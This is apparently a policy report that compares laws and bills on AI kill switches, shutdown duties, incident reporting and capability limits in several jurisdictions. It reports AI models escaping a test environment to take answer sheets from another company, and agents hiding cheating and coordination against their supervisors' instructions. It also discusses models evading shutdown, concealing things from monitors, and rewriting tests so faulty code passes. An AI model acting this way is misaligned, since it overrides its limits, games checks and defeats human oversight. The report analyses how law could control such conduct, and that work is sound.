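The Act does not require developers to prepare a way to comply. A developer that hosts its model could cut off European customers, but one that has released the weights could do little more than take down its own download page.

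The Omnibus gave the AI Office stronger powers over certain AI systems, including some that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The National Law Review compares these powers to those of competition authorities. Officials may enter business premises, copy records and order a company to provide access to its AI system. A company that defies a decision can face a penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is about €1.4 million a day.

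These tools suit disputes better than emergencies like Knight Capital's, in which the firm lost most of its money in 45 minutes. Before finding a violation, the AI Office must send the company preliminary findings, and the company then gets a reasonable period to comply.

### California

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the act, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so developers cannot stay below the threshold by moving work to those stages. The act covers only developers that used that much computation themselves, so it excludes companies that fine-tune someone else's model and probably those that distill a large model into a small one.

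A second threshold defines "large" frontier developers as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year. It counts all revenue, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act would count only revenue from AI.

Large developers must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. It must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, reduces risks, protects unreleased weights, responds to critical incidents, and handles models that get around oversight inside the company. The company chooses the thresholds and the safeguards. The act does not require a governor, a kill switch or a backup.

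A company that volunteered a kill switch could still be held to it under the act. A large developer that breaks its own framework violates the act, so a promise in the framework to keep a tested shutdown procedure would be binding. The company could later drop the promise if it published the change and a justification within 30 days. The penalty for each violation is up to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

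Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties. They must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents, but the act's penalty clause names only large developers. DeepSeek could fall into this smaller group if it had little revenue and trained a model above the threshold.

The reporting duty covers a developer's loss of control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which apparently injured nobody, would have to qualify under another category, most likely the one for models that deceive their developer to undermine its controls. That category requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

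In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) proposed that developers disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control in a critical incident. The committee stressed that this would require only disclosure, whereas SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut models down. The enacted law omits the disclosure requirement, so Californians can learn whether a developer has a kill switch only if the developer chooses to tell them.

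The thresholds may soon change. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, with the first due by January 1, 2027 (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). The department must consider how early a developer can tell that the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the answer, which are close to the criteria that Bommasani and colleagues proposed. The review concerns who counts as a frontier developer and would not by itself add a shutdown duty.

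Two more California laws, from September 2026, deal with the people who would check compliance with such a duty. The first, SB 813 (text in CalMatters' *SB 813*, 2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which would assess the risks of AI systems. No developer has to hire one, and *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed one of the law's standards would be relevant evidence but would not settle the case.

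The second law requires AI auditors to register with the state from January 1, 2029. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from examining their own work and requires them to report what they could not assess and to keep their records for ten years. Neither law has a compute or revenue threshold.

AB 1405 covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. California does not require a kill switch, so an auditor would have one to check only if the company had promised it in its SB 53 framework. The state also does not require frontier developers to undergo such audits. In July 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) noted that California had enacted no independent audit requirement for AI, and the final version of SB 813 did not add one.

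The two laws would still help if the legislature later required kill switches, because the state would already be registering people who could inspect the switches. On the current schedule, that registration would not start before 2029. Random Lengths News reported that Newsom has told agencies to speed up work on both laws, and that his November recommendations would add shutdown protocols and state shutdown orders.

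### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The bill that first passed would have banned developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a limit based on danger rather than a fixed capability level. The amended act seems to have dropped that ban and follows California's approach, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

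New York is stricter about incidents, requiring developers to report them within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like the Illinois act, it requires plans and reports but not a shutdown capability. Illinois also requires a yearly audit, which could reveal that a shutdown procedure in a company's plan does not work.

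### Montana's missing shutdown clause

The original bill for Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 would have required a kill switch for AI that controlled all or part of a critical infrastructure facility, so that the operator could disable the AI and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. The operator would also have needed a fallback plan, a form of redundancy, with annual reviews and tests. Both duties would have depended on how the AI was used.

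The enacted version no longer appears to contain the clause, although some descriptions of the act still mention it. Operators must instead write a risk management policy that takes account of recognized guidance, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework. The policy could include a shutdown procedure, but the act does not require one.

The rest of the act instead protects the right to own and use computing resources. The state may restrict that right only in ways narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A Montana law that set a capability cutoff would have to meet this test or override it.

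### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, it has one set of duties for powerful models and another for sensitive uses. The first set depends on a training compute threshold, which a government decree sets at 10^26 FLOP, and on conditions about how advanced and how risky the system is. Developers of systems that meet these criteria must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor for safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry.

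The second set covers "high-impact" AI in areas such as energy, drinking water, health care, hiring and lending. Companies must provide human management and supervision, which could reasonably include a way to stop the system, but the act does not name a stop mechanism as Article 14 does. The ministry can order a company to halt or correct a violation. The fine for ignoring an order is at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is trivial for a large developer, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

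### China

China's binding rules do not use compute thresholds. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people needs a security assessment, and its provider must register the algorithm with regulators. The measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they would not cover an internal agent like the one in the server example.

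These measures require a provider that finds illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model and report the matter. The provider must also restrict, suspend or end service to people who use the AI for illegal purposes, which resembles the ability to suspend particular accounts in the AI Kill Switch Act. Regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or commits a serious one. But the measures do not require a means of stopping a model that resists its operator.

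A Chinese national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and revised it in September 2025. The revision discusses loss of control and recommends circuit breakers and "one-click" controls for extreme situations. Of the official texts covered here, it comes closest to recommending an external kill switch. The framework is not law and has no penalties, but it may still matter in practice because Chinese regulators have used the same committee's technical documents when deciding whether to approve chatbots.

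### The rules side by side

The table separates binding rules from voluntary ones. "None" means the text does not require the safeguard, although a company might adopt it to meet a more general duty to reduce risk.

| Instrument | Trigger | Governor duty | Shutdown duty | Redundancy duty | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Use, such as hiring or credit | General risk controls | Stop button or similar procedure | Optional | Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
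| EU AI Act, ban on abusive intimate images | Foreseeable output | Safeguards that reliably prevent it | None | None | Fines up to 7% of turnover or €35 million |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | High capability, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | None | None, but the Commission can seek a recall | None | Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Same models | Filters and staged release as examples | None specific | None | Indirect, through the AI Act |
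| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million revenue | None | None, unless the company's own framework has one | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Work as an AI auditor or verifier | None | None | None | Loss of designation or registration |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | None | None | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
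| Illinois act of 2026 | Training compute and $500 million revenue | None | None | None | Includes a yearly outside audit |
| Montana Right to Compute Act | AI control of critical infrastructure | None | None in the enacted text | None | No specific penalty |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP plus other conditions, or high-impact use | Human supervision for high-impact use | None specific | None | Orders, with fines up to 30 million won |
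| China, Interim Measures | Public generative AI service | Controls on illegal content | Stop illegal output and suspend offending users | None | Orders to suspend service |
| China, Safety Governance Framework (guidance) | Risk level | Recommended | Circuit breakers recommended | None binding | None directly |

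## What would the American kill switch bills require?

The AI Kill Switch Act, the most detailed proposal in Congress, would require the largest AI companies to be able to stop their own models. It would not require them to have a second switch, keep the switch out of the model's reach, or test it before an emergency. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would also have required cloud companies to have a switch and developers to hire outside auditors, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

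### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 applied to a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. It also applied to a company that fine-tuned such a model with at least 3×10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. The first version would have included models that used less computation but performed about as well on standard benchmarks. Legislators removed that test before the final vote.

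Before starting to train a model, developers would have needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the model's training, the finished model and any modified versions, as far as the developer controlled them. Developers would have had to describe in their safety plans when they would carry out a shutdown, and to consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. Because the duty started before training, it would have covered models that a company used only internally. From 2026, outside auditors would have checked compliance each year.

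Cloud companies would also have had to be able to shut down any machines a customer was using to train or run a covered model, if the customer had bought enough computing power to train one. This would have added a second switch, controlled by the cloud company, for developers that rented their computers but not for those that owned their data centers.

The shutdown duty worried people who work with downloadable models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in *Fortune* in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody might switch off. By then Wiener had limited the duty to copies that the developer controlled, which largely answered her objection but also exempted every downloaded copy. OpenAI opposed the bill and preferred federal regulation. Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

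Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He argued in his veto message that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Both objections concern who must comply, and they apply equally to the federal bill that followed.

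### Who the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The U.S. House of Representatives bill, H.R. 9917, keeps SB 1047's $100 million figure but drops the FLOP count. It applies to systems "developed" with that much computing power. "Developed" is broader than "trained", so the figure might include computing used for experiments or for generating training data. The Secretary of Homeland Security would determine the market price of cloud computing, but that provision does not specify whether to use the current price or the price at the time of training.

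A company must also have earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means one particular model, this leaves a large gap. Every new model would be outside the Act until the January after its release, regardless of what the company earned from its other models, and the company might have replaced it by then. The Secretary could close the gap by treating all of a company's large models as one technology.

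Within 90 days of enactment, and every year after that, the Secretary must update the definitions of who and what the Act covers, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The factors to consider include the burden on small businesses, the need to cover companies whose work could advance cyber or biological capabilities, and the way a developer releases its weights. The dollar figures can therefore change, and officials could lower the revenue test to reach a company like DeepSeek.

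The Act exempts anyone who operates a system, or offers it to others, only for personal, academic or noncommercial use, and the Secretary has no control over this exemption. A laboratory that gave away a very capable model on noncommercial terms would have no duties under the Act.

### What a covered company would have to build

Covered companies would have to keep the four abilities described earlier: stopping inference, ending access, suspending accounts and shutting down. They would have to be able to suspend any account that they or the Secretary identify as posing a risk of a serious incident, a violation of law or a breach of the terms of service.

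H.R. 9917 does not define shutting a system down or distinguish it from stopping inference. Shutdown might include stopping training, which SB 1047 listed expressly, but a company could argue that taking its service offline was enough. The bill also sets no time limit, so a switch that takes six hours might comply, whereas SB 1047 required a prompt shutdown.

All four abilities act at the developer's end, so they would not affect the server agent's running scripts or its passwords. The company that issued the passwords has no duty under the Act.

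The measures that the Secretary must merely "consider", which include the governors, would apply when there was evidence of a credible risk:

- throttling the model's speed, its users' access or its computing power
- disabling or restricting one of its capabilities
- suspending the system or shutting it down
- moving work that depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version

The Secretary must also consider whether such a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, but the Act does not require the Secretary to impose any of the measures considered.

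Public descriptions of the bill often make it sound stricter than it is. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* says companies would have to be able to reduce a system's computing power and disable single capabilities. 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a campaign page with text from ControlAI, says companies would have to submit their systems for testing before deployment, which the bill does not require.

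The binding rule is due 90 days after enactment, but CISA has 180 days to publish its voluntary standards for shutting systems down. Companies could therefore have to build their switches before the standards are published.

### Incidents, reports and penalties

The Act defines four kinds of "covered incident":

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
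- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The bill's examples of loss of control include a system disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, changing its own safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

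Only one type of incident, unintended conduct, requires any harm. Read literally, the definition covers a coding agent that rewrites a test so that its faulty program passes, because the agent is pursuing a goal nobody intended. A developer with millions of users could see this many times a day and would have to report each case it knew about. Unless the Secretary interprets the definition narrowly, important reports could get lost among trivial ones. The concealment type is also hard to apply, because proving that a model hid an intention requires knowing what the intention was.

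A company must report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, compared with 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The delay matters because the Secretary can order a shutdown only after determining that a covered incident has occurred, and often only the company will know about it. The bill does not list what a report must contain, and it exempts nonpublic information in the reports from freedom of information laws.

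Violations can cost up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day if the company breaks the rules on emergency orders. A company that earns $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day, so even the lower penalty could exceed the daily AI income of the smallest covered companies. For a company that earns $20 billion a year, the lower penalty is less than 4% of daily revenue and the higher one about 36%. The Secretary must consider how serious the violation was, whether the company acted in good faith, and whether it disclosed the problem itself.

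### What the text leaves out

A covered company must "maintain a technical capability" to do the four things, but the bill sets no standard for how reliable that capability must be. A company could run its only switch through the same login service as everything else, or put it on a machine that the model administers. If the model then disabled the switch, the company would have to report a covered incident, but the bill would not have required it to make the switch difficult to disable beforehand.

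The bill does not require a drill either. The Secretary must verify by audit, inspection or similar means that a company has carried out an emergency order, but that check comes after the emergency. Before an emergency, officials may investigate and demand documents, which could include any test records the company has.

A clause on minor violations makes this omission worse. Under the Act, a technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company that never tests its switch may never discover a defect, and one whose switch had not worked for a year could avoid any penalty by repairing it within 30 days of finding out.

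The earlier example shows how much this could reduce reliability. A switch that is tested every six months and has a 1% chance of failing on demand develops hidden faults at about 4% a year. If nobody tested it for three years, the chance that it was broken would rise to about 11%. The trading rules, by contrast, require a yearly review.

CISA might be able to fill some of these gaps. Its rule could interpret "maintain" to include regular testing, but a company could challenge that reading, and since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The voluntary standards could recommend backups and separate equipment, but no company would have to follow them. An amendment requiring companies to test their switches every year and send CISA the results would be more secure. Congress could also copy SB 1047's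 duty on cloud companies, which would give many developers a second switch they wouldn't have to build.

### The July 2026 break-in

On July 21, two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into another company's systems. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking abilities internally when they combined several security weaknesses to get out of its research environment and into the working systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that the models were after the answer sheets for the test, which they found in a Hugging Face database.

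The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as an answer to the problems the break-in caused. However, the copy of the bill on Lieu's website has a drafting date of July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The bill's drafters probably had other dangers in mind, and it is poorly suited to this one.

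The unreleased model might be outside the Act, because the text supports two readings of "such technology". On the narrow reading, a company has duties only for technology that it makes available to others and that earned $500 million the year before. The unreleased model met neither condition, and even GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt if OpenAI first sold it in 2026. On the broad reading, OpenAI is covered because of its other products, and its duty to be able to shut down "such technology" might extend to a model still in the laboratory.

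Even if the Act applied to both models, the break-in might not be a covered incident. All four kinds must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the models were in a structured test. OpenAI could argue that everything the models did was part of that test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could reasonably reply that the models' actions stopped being red-teaming once the models left that environment. Hugging Face had also not agreed to take part. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a court would have to decide.

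It is also unclear whether the models' behavior meets the definition of loss of control. They were trying to get the answers to a test that OpenAI had asked them to solve, so they were arguably pursuing the goal OpenAI intended, but by a method it did not intend. The government could instead cite the example about changing safety restrictions without authorization, if escaping a test environment counts as that.

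The exclusion for testing is useful because developers deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown to study the behavior, and a duty to report every such experiment would discourage this research. Congress could keep the exclusion but count any effect on a computer outside the test environment as an incident.

If the Act had applied, it would probably have changed the reporting more than the outcome. OpenAI ran both models on systems it controlled and presumably could have stopped them. It appears to have lacked a quick decision after the June 27 warning that Axios reported, and the Act requires neither monitoring nor a person with authority to decide. If the June warning had made OpenAI aware of a covered incident, its report would have been due on July 12, nine days before it told the public.

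Lieu's office also cites Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which the Department of Commerce shut down under an export law because of their hacking abilities. It is not clear that the Act would have helped there either, because it does not count a dangerous ability as an incident or a model's obedience to a criminal as loss of control. Unless the models also hid something or resisted their operators, the Secretary would have had to wait for ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

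### The FRONTIER Act

Another House bill introduced on the same day, the FRONTIER Act, would cover the July break-in better but would not require a kill switch. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, the lead Democrat. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Obernolte's office, describes the bill as part of a broader framework called the Great American AI Act.

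The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, covers any developer that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started to. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Every such developer must report critical safety incidents and publish basic information about its new models. Heavier duties depend on the company's finances over the past three years:

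| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | None |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly outside audit, registration |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Assessments at least every six months by a licensed verifier |

The spending test covers companies that the AI Kill Switch Act would not. A laboratory that spends $400 million a year on development and earns $20 million would be in the "large" tier, although its revenue is far below $500 million. A laboratory with no sales would still have to report incidents.

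The bill lets the Commerce Department's new Under Secretary for AI Security raise these thresholds but not lower them. If smaller models became more dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary could raise or lower the threshold.

Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident even if no one is hurt and even if it happens during testing. The only exclusion is for deception in an evaluation designed to provoke it. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the break-in within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. But "loss of control" is undefined, so a developer could argue that models looking for test answers were doing what it wanted.

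The FRONTIER Act could indirectly lead developers to adopt a shutdown capability. Large developers must follow their own published frameworks, which must cover incident response. The Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for these frameworks and could include a tested shutdown procedure. Licensed verifiers could also recommend a kill switch to very large developers and would then judge their replies, but the bill doesn't clearly oblige developers to accept the recommendation.

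Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but developers would not have to build a way to stop it. Most developers that host their own models could probably comply with a suspension, but nobody would have checked in advance. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a way to stop unreleased models, but its power to order a stop depends on a definition of incident that leaves out tests.

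The bill would also limit California by barring states from imposing new duties on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. A kill switch requirement does not clearly fall into any of these areas, so the state could probably still adopt one. But it might not be able to require an independent audit of the switch, since the ban covers outside checks of whether a developer meets a safety requirement. Nobody outside the company would then have tested the switch, which is also a problem with the AI Kill Switch Act.

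### Kennedy's bill and the Stop Rogue AI Act

The simplest proposal is the AI Emergency Button Act from Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana. It would require anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch, and the company, not the government, would decide when to use it. On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

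Paul objected mainly to the bill's scope, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. When Kennedy described the bill on the Senate floor, he relied on the word "advanced", which is vague without a numerical threshold. The thresholds in the AI Kill Switch Act address most of Paul's objection, because few makers of medical software earn $500 million from AI.

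The House bill also covers companies that operate "a system that incorporates" a covered model, if they meet the other tests. A large software company that built a prescription checker on somebody else's model and earned enough from it could have its own shutdown duty. The company could easily turn off its product, but it might need the model's developer to help stop inference. Suddenly withdrawing a tool that pharmacists rely on is the kind of disruption that worried Paul.

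Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards, but Kennedy refused because he thought another study would delay action. The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* reported that Kennedy considered his own bill imperfect but necessary.

The Stop Rogue AI Act focuses on organizations that use AI agents. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, and Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced it on September 9. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Gottheimer's office, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards for finding every agent on a network, verifying who built and operates it, and monitoring it in real time. Organizations should also be able to deny or revoke an agent's access at any time.

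These standards would suit the server agent better than anything in the other bills. They would amount to a governor and an external kill switch, provided the agent could not restore its own passwords. A company would also need the inventory, because it cannot switch off an agent it does not know about. No compute or revenue threshold applies, so even a modest model would be covered if its passwords gave it broad access.

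The standards would bind only federal agencies and their contractors, which would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents. They would be guidance for everyone else. The federal market is large, though, and software vendors that adapt their products for the government may sell the same version to others. The bill's supporters include Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, network security companies that would probably gain customers from it.

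### The bills compared

| Bill | Who must comply | What they must be able to do | Backup or testing of the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Developers above 10^26 operations and $100 million, and their cloud companies | Promptly stop training and every copy they control | Separate switch at the cloud company, yearly outside audit |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 | Companies offering models above $100 million in compute, with $500 million in revenue from them | Stop inference, end access, suspend accounts, shut down | None required |
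| AI Emergency Button Act | Sellers of "advanced" AI models | Switch the model off | Not in Kennedy's public description |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal agencies and contractors | Find, monitor and cut off agents | Monitoring of agents, but no announced backup duty |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Developers above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Report incidents and follow a safety framework | Outside audits of the framework |

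No single bill covers both the model's developer and the company that gives an agent its passwords. The AI Kill Switch Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act together would cover both, and their duties do not conflict. Even if both passed, an ordinary company without federal contracts could run a server agent without any kill switch of its own.

### Prospects in the lame-duck session

Congress does not appear to have voted on any of these federal bills since Paul's objection. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and neither appears to have approved it. The session that began after the November elections has little time left. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors would have to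 reintroduce them.

Lack of public support is probably not the reason. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86% of voters favored a guaranteed shutdown capability, although people are more likely to support an off switch when the question does not mention costs. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that members of both parties expected no legislation to advance. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, explained, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

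Senators were also negotiating a broader bill in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. If the new Congress takes up that draft, a kill switch requirement might become one provision of the broader bill.

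## Where would the capability limit lie, and who wants one?

No country has a general capability limit for AI, and the proposals for one disagree widely about where to put it. Two set it by training compute, one at 10^24 FLOP and the other at 10^27. The main bill in Congress describes the forbidden ability in words. Two Californian proposals would limit how AI improves or how fast it does so. Only one of the five proposals clearly requires kill switches for systems just below its limit.

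### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced this bill on September 23, 2026, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version a day later. According to The Next Web's *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (2026), the bill would ban building or deploying artificial superintelligence. It defines this as any system whose cognitive performance exceeds that of humans in most domains or tasks, or any system capable of planning and bringing about humanity's destruction or loss of power.

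The first definition doesn't specify which humans and which domains count. A system might beat the average adult at nearly everything and still lose to specialists in most fields. Whoever lists the domains also influences the result. If the list had 50 kinds of mental work, "most" would mean at least 26, and splitting mathematics into five entries could put a system over the limit.

The sponsors changed this definition before they introduced the bill. Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The September 23 press release, which Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses "exceeds" and "most domains" instead.

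Today's leading models probably met the earlier definition. They match or beat most people at a broad range of tasks, including programming, mathematics, translation and written questions in law and medicine. Whether they meet the later definition depends on who they are compared with. The strongest models arguably already outperform the average adult at most purely mental tasks. Compared with the best specialists, they do better in some fields and worse in others, especially on long projects where nobody can quickly check the result. The sponsors probably mean systems that do not exist yet, since Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, but a court would start from the bill's wording. The sponsors could remove much of the doubt by naming the comparison group, for example "leading experts".

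The second definition is closer to what the sponsors fear, but testers can't run a trial in which a model overthrows a government. They would have to break the task into parts, such as hacking, persuading people and copying itself to other computers, and then decide how many parts are enough to exceed the limit. They would also have to decide whether safeguards count, because the same weights might be able to disempower people without a kill switch but not with a reliable one. A company could stay below the limit by improving its kill switch if the law judged the system together with its safeguards, but not if it judged the weights alone.

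### A lower line that matters sooner

Another ban in the bill would probably be the first to apply to real systems. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify the system's own functions. A Chinese-language report, HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, also lists evading shutdown commands, unauthorized cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement.

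Some existing models have already shown several of these traits. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face, tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. The deception trait could cover many more models, because any chatbot that can bluff in a card game has the capacity to deceive humans. The regulator would need a way to distinguish the ability to write a false sentence from a tendency to mislead the people in charge.

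The bill would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, which would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands. Removal is difficult because training a model to refuse a task tends to suppress the behavior but leave the underlying knowledge in place, so further training can bring the behavior back. For shutdown, a switch on equipment that the system cannot reach is more reliable than removing the capability, and it needs no retraining. The sponsors don't mention a required kill switch in their summaries, but the department could accept one as a way to comply.

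### The pause

The bill's restricted band starts at 10^25 operations, the same figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the count includes both integer and floating-point operations and that the new department's secretary would adjust the threshold every year. Counting integer operations prevents developers from avoiding the threshold by training with integer arithmetic.

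The bill would first freeze this band. Until the department was fully staffed and had set its rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. Models already on sale would apparently stay available. After the freeze, a company would need a charter to build or sell such systems, and would have to submit a plan before development and get approval before public release. The department could make a governor and a kill switch conditions of the charter, which would make the bill very similar to the three-band rule.

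The freeze has two weaknesses. Read literally, the ban on modifying a system would stop a developer from retraining a released model to fix a security flaw. The end of the freeze also depends on staffing the AI department. The Department of Homeland Security opened about two months after Congress created it in 2002, but it was mostly a merger of existing agencies, and the AI department would have far less to start from. The President would nominate its secretary, so a President who disliked the bill could prolong the freeze by leaving posts empty.

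The bill's penalties are much heavier than those in any AI law now in force in the United States. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly break the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Employees without decision-making power could be banned from the industry for ten years. A company could lose its authorization to operate and forfeit the assets involved, and HK01 reports that the government could dissolve it. By comparison, the maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

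### A treaty that bans training above 10^24 FLOP

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long argued that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, published a draft treaty in November 2025 for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would be legal, but developers would have to report them and accept monitoring. Smaller runs would require neither.

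These thresholds are very low. At October's rental price for an H100 and the 40% utilization assumed earlier, a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.9 million and a run of 10^22 about $19,000. The ban would cover many companies not usually considered frontier developers, and the monitored band would include university departments.

The treaty would also require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. This threshold fits the training limits because, on the same assumptions, 16 H100s need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP but about five years to reach 10^24. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring could therefore secretly train a model in the monitored band, but could hardly train one above the ban's threshold unless its owner linked it to many others.

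Better training methods would still weaken the limit. If they tripled what each FLOP achieves every year, in five years a legal run of 10^24 FLOP would do as much as a run of 2.4×10^26 does now. The draft therefore also bans research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. This ban is probably its most intrusive part and the hardest to enforce, because research is harder for inspectors to monitor than chips.

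The draft treaty doesn't appear to require governors or kill switches. If the ban holds, no newly trained model should be strong enough to need them. But the treaty is meant to preserve access to current AI applications, and many of those rely on models trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP. Those older models would be the strongest systems still running and would have no kill switch unless some other law required one.

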